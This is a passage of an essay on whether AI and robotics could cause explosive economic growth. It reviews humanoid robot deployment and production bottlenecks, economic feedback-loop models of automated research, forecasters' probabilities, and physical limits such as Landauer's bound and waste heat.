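Few humanoid robots go to factories. In the first half of 2026, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting training data, 19% to serving and guiding customers, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to warehouses, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). That manufacturing share amounts to about 2,800 humanoids, whereas factories installed an average of roughly 300,000 industrial robots every six months in 2025.

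The firm behind the 19,100 figure says that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70% of shipments. This agrees with Counterpoint's breakdown if "commercial" includes uses such as dancing in a theme park, since Counterpoint's shares for everything except research and data also add up to 70%.

Much of the demand comes from governments. A Reuters investigation, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Khaleej Times, 2026), found that Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. At a subsidised training centre in Liuzhou, people steer more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks to produce training data. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a beginner one in 300. Government-funded production can still lower costs and build a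 supply chain, but it could fall quickly if governments lost interest.

### Robots at work in factories

For decades, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robot arms to build new ones, in plants that can run for long periods with almost no one present. Yet the number of industrial robots has grown slowly, because these plants still need parts and machines that people helped to make elsewhere, and because demand for arms has been limited. An ordinary arm repeats a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car, and is little use for work that varies.

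Some robots that adapt to what they see are now in regular commercial use, mostly in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stores items of very different shapes at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, though someone has to bring it to the right place. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the reliability of such systems above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists.

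Humanoids in factories are mostly still on trial. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) collected some results, all reported by the companies themselves:

- At an electronics manufacturer, a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error.
- On a line for seat-belt parts, a robot cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.
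- In clothing factories, robots separated pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for one product and one type of cloth.

If the error-free shift was typical, the robot's true error rate is probably below about one in 760. That would be good enough for many jobs, but a company can choose which shift to report. At a 97% success rate, a robot that handled a piece every 15 seconds would fail about every eight minutes, so a worker would have to stay nearby. The maker of the fabric robots still estimates one would pay for itself in 18 months. Its general manager says humanoids can do individual steps well but can't run a whole production process without people.

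The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, with a claimed success rate of 99% at human speed. The task is difficult because the attached cables twist and sag. But such results come from individual stations. Humanoids in general work at about 20% of human speed, according to TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas* (2026), and car makers such as Xiaomi and Geely mostly rely on conventional arms.

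### Long and unfamiliar tasks

A robot that could help build many kinds of machine would have to do long jobs and cope with objects it had never handled. Rivière and Denain reviewed the best results available in February 2026:

| Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Plugging in four types of rigid connector | 100% | 27 seconds each |
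| Sorting packages for an hour | About 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | A fifth of human speed |
| A set of difficult household tasks, such as using a key | About 52% on average | A fifth of human speed for the key |

Most of these systems start from a model trained on a wide range of data, which developers then train further for a specific task. In a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, such a model matched or beat single-task systems on nearly every task. But broad training has not yet made robots good at unfamiliar work. Although models from the company Physical Intelligence can fold laundry and tidy in homes they have never seen, developers have not shown that robots can switch to new objects or places for most other tasks.

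Long tasks are harder still because errors add up. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Optimus has about 10,000 parts (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If fitting each part took one step, a robot with 99.9% reliability would make about ten mistakes on every Optimus it assembled. In February 2026, no robot could assemble an ordinary piece of IKEA furniture by itself. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a person put in the screws.

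Slowness matters less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Control software has presumably improved since February, and Counterpoint Research expects gains from models that also predict the result of each movement. But in December the firm still described factory and warehouse humanoids as at the proof-of-concept stage, and said clearer growth was likely in the first half of 2027.

### What happened when demand jumped

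If robots did become able to do most manual work, manufacturers would suddenly have almost unlimited demand and could raise as much money as they needed. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which a shock, usually a war, had a similar effect on the production of complicated goods. They compared how much output multiplied each year before and after the shock.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Increase in the multiple |
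|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 times |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | No growth | 1.7-fold | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | No growth | 4.65-fold | 4.65 times |
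| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 times |

They conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. The first four rows fit that range, but rubber is far above it and drones are below it. Rubber production started from almost nothing, and even with wartime funding the industry took four years to build. A case in which production was already growing is a better comparison for robots.

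Output of quadruped robots has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. A shock of this size would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière expect output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to double every 10 to 16 months.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock comes. Current output fits this path fairly well. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at 64,000 a year, and would reach about 220,000 a year by the end of 2027 if they doubled every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, which the shock would raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years after the shock, production would be roughly 9 million to 34 million a year, close to their rounded range of 10 million to 30 million.

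The result depends heavily on the growth rate before the shock, which is the least reliable number for humanoids. If humanoid output were doubling every 12 months instead of nine, the same calculation would give 4 million to 17 million. It is also uncertain whether wartime is a good comparison. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, a power no robot company has, but robots that replaced manual workers might be worth far more than any of the goods in the table.

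### Counting gears

Denain and Rivière also estimated which parts would run out, since the history of other products can't show this. They listed the parts in a typical humanoid and divided the world's yearly production of each part by the number a robot needs.

Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. They lower the motor's speed and increase its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

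| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Reducer supply therefore limits production to at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times 2025 output. The actual limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. Even so, reducers would not hold back production for a while. If production doubled every nine months from its late-2026 rate, it would reach 500,000 humanoids a year around the end of 2028. Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week, just over a million a year, would exceed that limit a year earlier.

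Better hands would lower the limit. The humanoid in this calculation has simple hands, whereas Tesla's Optimus has dozens of small actuators to move its fingers. Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of these gears instead of 12, and today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Existing suppliers also may not be able to make reducers small enough for fingers. But warehouse work and simple manufacturing don't need human-like hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with plain grippers.

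Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and no clean rooms. Chinese firms are expanding quickly and accept low profits. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a jump in demand. If demand did jump, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year.

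### Building the factories

New factories also take time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory and started trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China if funding is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, though companies can convert an existing car factory in six to ten months.

Two cases from 2026 suggest that small or early production lines can start even sooner. The supplier Lingyi went from planning to production in four months at a Beijing plant with an initial target of 10,000 robots a year. Tesla made its last Model S and Model X cars at Fremont in early May and was producing Optimus robots there by October. Neither case shows how long it takes to reach full output.

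Slow construction has mattered more to American buyers since July 2026, when the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. Chinese companies sell nearly all of the world's humanoids, so American companies would have to build most of their own.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about ten square kilometres of factory floor, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes a factory can make 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, which is the target for a plant owned by the American company Agility, cut by 40% to allow for optimism. The plant actually makes at most a twelfth as many, but car factories reach about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the assumption is reasonable for a mature industry.

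### Production in 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into estimates of yearly production rates at the end of 2030, again assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027:

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
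| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than those from past shocks because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. The humanoid estimates are still higher than most market forecasts, which do not assume a sudden jump in ability. The research firm that WAM cites expects half a million humanoids a year by 2030, and BofA Global Research expects 1.2 million.

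The date of the shock is the weakest assumption. Robots would have to be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, when Tesla hopes to make its first deliveries to customers. A two-year delay in reaching that ability would push back the whole schedule by about as long. Even 10 million humanoids would add little to the workforce at first. Working around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of about 30 million people, while billions of people do physical work today.

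### Where robots would first speed up production

These estimates leave out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the schedule only after the first few waves of production, when many capable robots are already at work.

Robots would probably save more time in other work than in final assembly. One estimate is that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, whom companies could train while building the factories. Replacing these workers with robots would make humanoids cheaper but would do little to relieve the shortage of reducers.

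The loop is more likely to start with training data. According to TV Azteca, industry estimates suggest that capable robots need about 100 million hours of data, compared with 500,000 hours available today. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi expects about 90 useful hours a day from 40 robots, or 2.25 hours each. Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots for practice. At Cixi's rate, 20,000 robots would take six years to fill the gap. If they could practise by themselves for 20 hours a day, they would take about eight months. The 100 million hours is a guess, but data collection clearly speeds up when there are more robots and when each needs less supervision.

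Robots could also help make reducers, since loading machine tools and inspecting gears are repetitive tasks done in a controlled setting. Ordinary robot arms can already do some of this work. China's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 industrial robots in 2025, up 44% from the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026).

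Robots will probably take on factory construction later, because building sites change constantly and today's robots handle change badly. But the time they saved there would add up over successive waves of new factories. Suppose humanoid production starts at 200,000 a year and doubles with each wave, and each wave takes eight months. After three years, production would be about 4.5 million a year. If robots cut the time to six months for every wave after the second, it would be about 8 million.

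## What happens when the loops run together

Each loop produces something the others use. Better software helps design better chips, better chips run more software, and the revenue from that software buys more chips. Robots that speed up factory construction would help every other loop too, because more factories mean more chips and more AI. Together, the loops can therefore keep accelerating even if each is too weak to do so alone.

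### How weak loops add up

The amount of work AI can do is roughly the product of its software's efficiency, the computing power per dollar of chips, and the money invested in chips. When each of these rises by a few per cent, the amount of work rises by about the sum of those percentages.

Suppose that 10% more AI labour eventually makes software 5% more efficient. On its own, this loop dies out, because the 5% leads to another 2.5%, then to 1.25%, and the total, including the initial 10%, never exceeds 20%. But suppose the same 10% also makes chips 4% better and earns enough to buy 2% more of them. No single loop returns more than half of what goes into it, but together they raise AI labour by 11% in the next round, by about 12% in the one after, and by more each time.

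### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (working paper 35155 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research), extend this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive when

f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + r_A × f_A / labour share > 1

Each f is the share of people's tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each r measures the returns to research in the corresponding field. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers.

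Each term gives the percentage by which AI labour rises in the next round if it rises by 1% now. If AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to research effort. With returns of 5, chips become 1% better, which has the same effect as 1% more AI labour. In production, 1% more AI labour raises output by f_Y per cent once companies have added buildings and machines to match, and the extra output pays for more chips. General research makes the whole economy more productive, which leads to extra investment that raises output again. Dividing by the labour share accounts for that investment.

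The economists use returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other research, and a labour share of 0.6. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is 7.53 times that share, so growth becomes explosive when AI has taken over 13% of tasks. The table shows how much AI would have to automate in other cases, and what happens if returns in hardware are lower than 5.

| What AI automates | Share needed if r_H = 5 | If r_H = 2 | If r_H = 1 |
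|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of tasks everywhere | 13% | 22% | 28% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 100%, the sum is exactly one, so the loop in the last row is at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's range for r in software, 0.4 to 3.6, includes values below and above one.

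The low thresholds in the first column depend on hardware returns of 5, the figure from the history of Moore's law. If thinking was only 40% of the research effort behind Moore's law, the second column is the better guide. The third column would apply if returns also fell as chips approached their physical limits.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, adds that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive. The column also says that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production, but the formula gives only five times. Ten is closer to the ratio between hardware research and general research.

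### Machines that multiply and machines that improve

Fully automating production without automating any research also makes the sum exactly one. Output then grows much faster than today but at a constant rate, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of machines that build machines. Automating research too would let the machines improve as well as multiply.

Automating research and automating production each make up for a weakness of the other. Automating research alone has a limited effect because ideas get harder to find. Automating all general research, for example, would contribute only 0.53, well short of the threshold of one. Growth from automated production avoids this problem but does not accelerate. If production were fully automated, automating even a small part of research would push the sum above one, because each new generation of machines would be both larger and slightly better.

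The mix also affects the initial growth rate. An economy could reach a sum of 1.1 by automating 22% of hardware research or by automating all of production and a little research. The two are equal under the condition, but the second economy would have a far larger automated workforce and could grow quickly from the start.

### Six years to infinity

Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with this much automation, based on recent trends in AI progress, and found that growth reaches infinity within six years.

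Crossing the threshold does not fix such a date. For a simple case with one growing quantity, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the time to infinity as

time = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)

Here Φ (phi) is the overall strength of the feedback, with explosive growth above one, and g is the growth rate at the start. The results vary enormously:

| Strength of feedback (Φ) | Starting growth of 3% a year | Starting growth of 100% a year |
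|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3,300 years | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 330 years | 10 years |
| 1.33 | 100 years | 3 years |
| 2 | 33 years | 1 year |

The world economy grows at about the first of these rates. The second is slightly slower than the recent growth of software efficiency, because a continuous rate of 100% means growing 2.7-fold in a year. A six-year timeline is therefore possible only because AI starts growing much faster than everything else. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

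If r_H were 1 instead of 5, the sum in their example would fall from 1.33 to 1.13. Growth would still be explosive, but by the simple formula it would take about two and a half times as long. Lowering r_S, the returns in software, to 0.6 would have a larger effect: the sum would be 0.93 and growth would not be explosive.

Delays are another reason to distrust the six-year figure. Hardware accounts for about three quarters of the amount by which the sum exceeds one, but OpenAI's Jalapeño chip takes about 33 months from the start of design to the bulk of its production, so six years allows only two such turns of the loop. Models of this type also use continuous equations, which leave out the minimum time per turn that Ord stresses. If a quantity starts at 2 and adds its own square in every turn, it grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, but it never reaches infinity, whereas in the continuous version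 it would do so by a fixed date. The simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate sharply than that it could do so in six years.

### How close the sum is to one today

The software loop alone seems to be below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each index point raises research productivity by 9%. The loop would need 15% to reach the threshold by itself, so it contributes about 0.6 of the required sum of one. With Davidson and colleagues' values for the rest of the economy, AI would have to take over about 6% of the tasks outside software research to make up the difference. If each index point raises research productivity by only 5%, AI would have to take over about 10% of those tasks.

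AI's effect on the wider economy is still hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

For a single AI company, the loop through revenue can be strong long before it shows up in national statistics. A company whose sales triple can buy many more chips without noticeably raising their price, but only while it is small compared with its suppliers. Once it outgrows that stage, the loop through the wider economy matters more, and the strength of that loop is much less certain. Including it adds five elasticities to the calculation, among them how much output rises as AI improves and how much AI improves with more data. Researchers have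 good estimates for few of the five.

### Why output may depend on the weakest link

The 13% threshold depends on the convenient assumption that doubling the output of one task always raises total output by the same percentage, however plentiful that task's output already is. Economists call this Cobb-Douglas production. Under this assumption, if AI did a tenth of all tasks and became a million times as productive at them, total output would rise fourfold, and a further millionfold gain would raise it fourfold again.

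Real tasks often depend on one another more than this. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold back growth even if AI automated nearly everything else. But they accepted that growth could explode if AI automated both production and research completely.

An economy with two equally important tasks shows the difficulty. Let a be the output of one task and b the output of the other, and suppose their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so that neither replaces the other well:

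total output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If both are 1, total output is 1. If AI raises a to 10, the total is 1.8. Raising a to 1,000 gives 1.998, and no increase in a alone can bring the total above 2. Raising both to 10 gives a total of 10, five times that limit.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy, usually with an elasticity of 0.3, which makes tasks even poorer substitutes. Software is about 2% of GDP. If AI could do all of today's software work in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by less than 1%, or by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would still rise by just under a fifth.

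These results are sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple GDP. They also assume that displaced workers do not take other jobs. Suppose AI takes over 95% of tasks in an economy where people had done all of them, and does them without limit. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold if the displaced workers stay at home. If they all move to the remaining 5% of tasks and do them equally well, it rises about 72-fold. Retraining would probably fall far short of that, but output of the remaining tasks could still rise a good deal without further automation. Epoch AI's GATE model shows a similar gap between the two cases.

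Jones and Tonetti find that since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs, yet American growth has stayed fairly stable. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, business productivity would have grown at least 87% less. That estimate assumes an elasticity of 0.3, and with an elasticity of 0.1 the figure is 57%. The exact numbers deserve little trust because they depend on rough, AI-generated dates for when each task was automated.

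History also gives some reason to doubt the 13% threshold. Companies have historically automated nearly 2% of people's remaining tasks a year, which adds up to 13% every seven or eight years, yet growth has never exploded. This is not a fair test of Davidson and colleagues' model, because most earlier machines improved more slowly than chips and did little research. But computers have taken over many tasks since the 1980s, and economic growth has not accelerated.

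Research also has weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) extremely fast, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI did not learn to make these choices, faster calculation would add less and less to the software loop.

### How fast automation would have to spread

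A weak link limits growth only until AI can do that task too. In the two-task example, when a is 1,000, doubling b from 1 to 2 doubles total output. The scarcer the remaining task becomes, the more a company can earn by automating it. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of the speed required. If machines improve fast enough on the tasks they already do, and workers move to the ones that are left, automation contributes to growth at a rate of

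x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of remaining tasks that companies automate each year and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3 and the historical x of 1.7%, automation adds about 2.4% a year. For the economy to grow 30% a year, companies would have to automate about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical pace.

Even this would produce only steady growth of 30%. For growth to keep accelerating, companies would have to automate a larger share of the remaining tasks each year than the year before. The remaining tasks would presumably be the hardest, so AI would have to improve faster than the tasks got harder. Progress on work that can be checked, such as programming, is weak evidence of whether AI can do this.

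Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the more cautious one, automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and reaches infinity shortly before 2060.

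The strength of the feedback in the computer-like future is about 2, double what an explosion requires. By the simple formula, infinity should arrive after 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links are removed only gradually. They delay the explosion, but prevent it only if some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest that running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night could need people for decades.

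A sector such as kindergartens may limit GDP without limiting the feedback loops, just as Binder's self-copying industry could grow without automating babysitters. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so a bottleneck anywhere slows the search for ideas. The loops are most affected by weak links inside them, such as compute for experiments, chip factories, and any research decisions that AI can't make.

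The two models are probably wrong in opposite directions. Davidson and colleagues treat software, hardware and other research separately, so AI can transform software years before it changes construction, but their simple threshold leaves out bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti include bottlenecks but assume that a single process automates all kinds of work, so their model cannot produce an early surge in AI research.

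Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) praises Jones's careful treatment of powerful AI but disagrees about how far growth will be constrained. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% it gives for Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the gap to automation arriving earlier than Jones assumes.

### How likely economists and forecasters think acceleration is

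*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is a broader review that predates most of these models. It defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. This is a lower bar than growth that keeps accelerating, since an economy growing at a constant rate above 30% a year would meet it.

They give three arguments that AI could bring such growth. The first is that output depends on ideas as well as on machines and workers. If money can buy AI workers as well as machines, doubling both also produces new ideas, so output more than doubles. They estimate that output would still more than double even if doubling machines and AI workers, without any new ideas, raised it by only about 60%.

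Another argument is that cheap AI workers could speed up growth even without new ideas. At 2023 prices, chips with the estimated computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. If AI software used that computing power as well as the brain does, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow more than 30% a year. Many Western countries have saved that share of their output. However, the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and a tenfold underestimate would raise the required investment to about all of the economy's output.

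Their last argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a one-time jump in output, even if growth then slowed. This argument requires the fewest assumptions because it doesn't depend on a lasting feedback loop, but such a jump would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation, and people's preference for human-made goods. They think many of these aren't quantified. Someone who argues that land is scarce, for example, has to show that this would cap growth at 5% rather than at 50%. They take regulation more seriously but doubt that governments could keep AI restricted everywhere for long, because a country that lifted its restrictions would gain a lot and training AI keeps getting cheaper. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century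 at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

For the feedback loops themselves, Forethought offers probabilities from Davidson, Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill. For each probability, the three assume that AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

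| Loops that AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% |

These estimates are judgements informed by past returns to research, not results of a model, and the three call them very rough. They give chip technology alone about 65% and chip production alone about 80%. Chip production gets the highest estimate because doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so even a small improvement in robot technology would make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but in the past new technology has more than made up for shortages.

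The combined figures are lower than the separate ones suggest. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them could accelerate alone would be about 83%. The joint figure is 75%, even though it should also include cases in which neither loop is strong enough alone but the two together are. The lower number makes sense only if the same unknowns affect both loops. For instance, if AI turns out to be a poor substitute for experiments, software and chip research would both suffer.

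Progress may start slowly even if it is very likely to accelerate eventually. Forethought describes three scenarios it considers fairly plausible. In the gradual one, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated factories slowly speed it up. In the bumpy one, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and the slower loops drive acceleration later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and factory building before its own progress levels off.

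Which countries lead could also depend on the kind of explosion. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are. If chip technology were also needed, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some control over the pace, because their companies make the chips and the machines used to make them. An explosion that depended on new factories, mines and power plants would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

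## The physical limits of energy, materials and speed

All these loops would eventually end, because chips, sunlight and ore are finite. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the same figures.

| Loop | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
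|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
| Chip technology | 6 | The minimum energy for erasing a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | The sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | The sun's total output |

That makes 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so the first 23 would take 23 years at that pace.

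### Software compared with a human learner

A human brain does perhaps 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. In 2025, before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10^29 calculations and used the model as a stand-in for the first AI as good as top human experts. If each calculation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as many to learn. There would then be room for better software to make training at least 100,000 times more efficient.

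Better learners than the brain are probably possible. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and they can share knowledge only through language. Davidson and Houlden guess that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which would bring the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Very little of this is measured. Estimates of the brain's computing power span about four orders of magnitude. The total also depends on the starting point, and drops from 12 orders of magnitude to 10 if expert-level AI needs only 10^27 calculations. Davidson interviewed various people about how large the gains beyond the brain might be, and calls the resulting limits "especially speculative". Davidson and Houlden used a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in their forecast, and Davidson later accepted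 that it should have been wider. Even 6 orders of magnitude would be a millionfold gain, so a ceiling on software is a weak argument against a large acceleration.

### Landauer's limit

The limit for chips has a firmer basis. When a computer erases a bit, a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0. Two possible states become one, and the second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered by at least as much, which they do by taking up heat. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the minimum, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961:

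energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase roughly 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought assumes that a simple calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out, with a few intermediate results. One joule could then power 3 × 10^19 calculations. Today's chips perform about 10^13 per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or six and a half orders of magnitude. The present kind of chip can probably improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

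The rest may be out of reach. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) points out that the limit applies to idealised, slow computing, and that today's logic gates typically release about 100,000 times the minimum heat. At 10^13 calculations per joule, this implies about 350 gate operations per calculation. If each operation erases a bit and engineers can't greatly reduce the number needed, chips' energy efficiency can improve by five orders of magnitude rather than six and a half. Cooling the chips would lower T, and with it the minimum heat, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

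A computer that never erased information could use less energy than Landauer's limit. Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) explains that such a machine would have to keep all its information, whereas today's AI constantly erases information to free up memory. Forethought's estimate of six orders of magnitude excludes this kind of computing, so the true ceiling could be higher.

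### Power for more chips

To estimate how far chip production could grow, Forethought assumed in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could one day use 10% to 30%, a hundredfold increase. It also assumed that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.

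The solar figure looks about ten times too high. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much is 60,000 terawatts. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder's study of solar power, estimates that panels covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. AI has also used up part of the hundredfold increase since then, because it now draws tens of gigawatts, or roughly 1% of the world's electricity. About four orders of magnitude is a more realistic figure for the increase still possible on Earth.

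### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* describes this as much less than the warming from greenhouse gases. A hundredfold rise in energy use, which takes fewer than seven doublings, would bring it to about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about the same amount of extra heat, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by roughly 3°C. Two more doublings of energy use would bring the heat to 16 watts per square metre.

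Energy use has grown about tenfold a century, and at that pace a hundredfold rise would take 200 years. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than seven. More efficient machines would allow more output for the same heat, since a chip might do twice as much with each joule, but any technology eventually releases the energy it uses as heat.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year. This is a poor forecast because it applies the recent growth rate of AI's power demand to all the energy people use. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) adds that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached boiling point.

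Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that waste heat is the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. He expects it to push industry into space eventually. Chips could move there early because they can send their results back to Earth.

### Sunlight, land and panels

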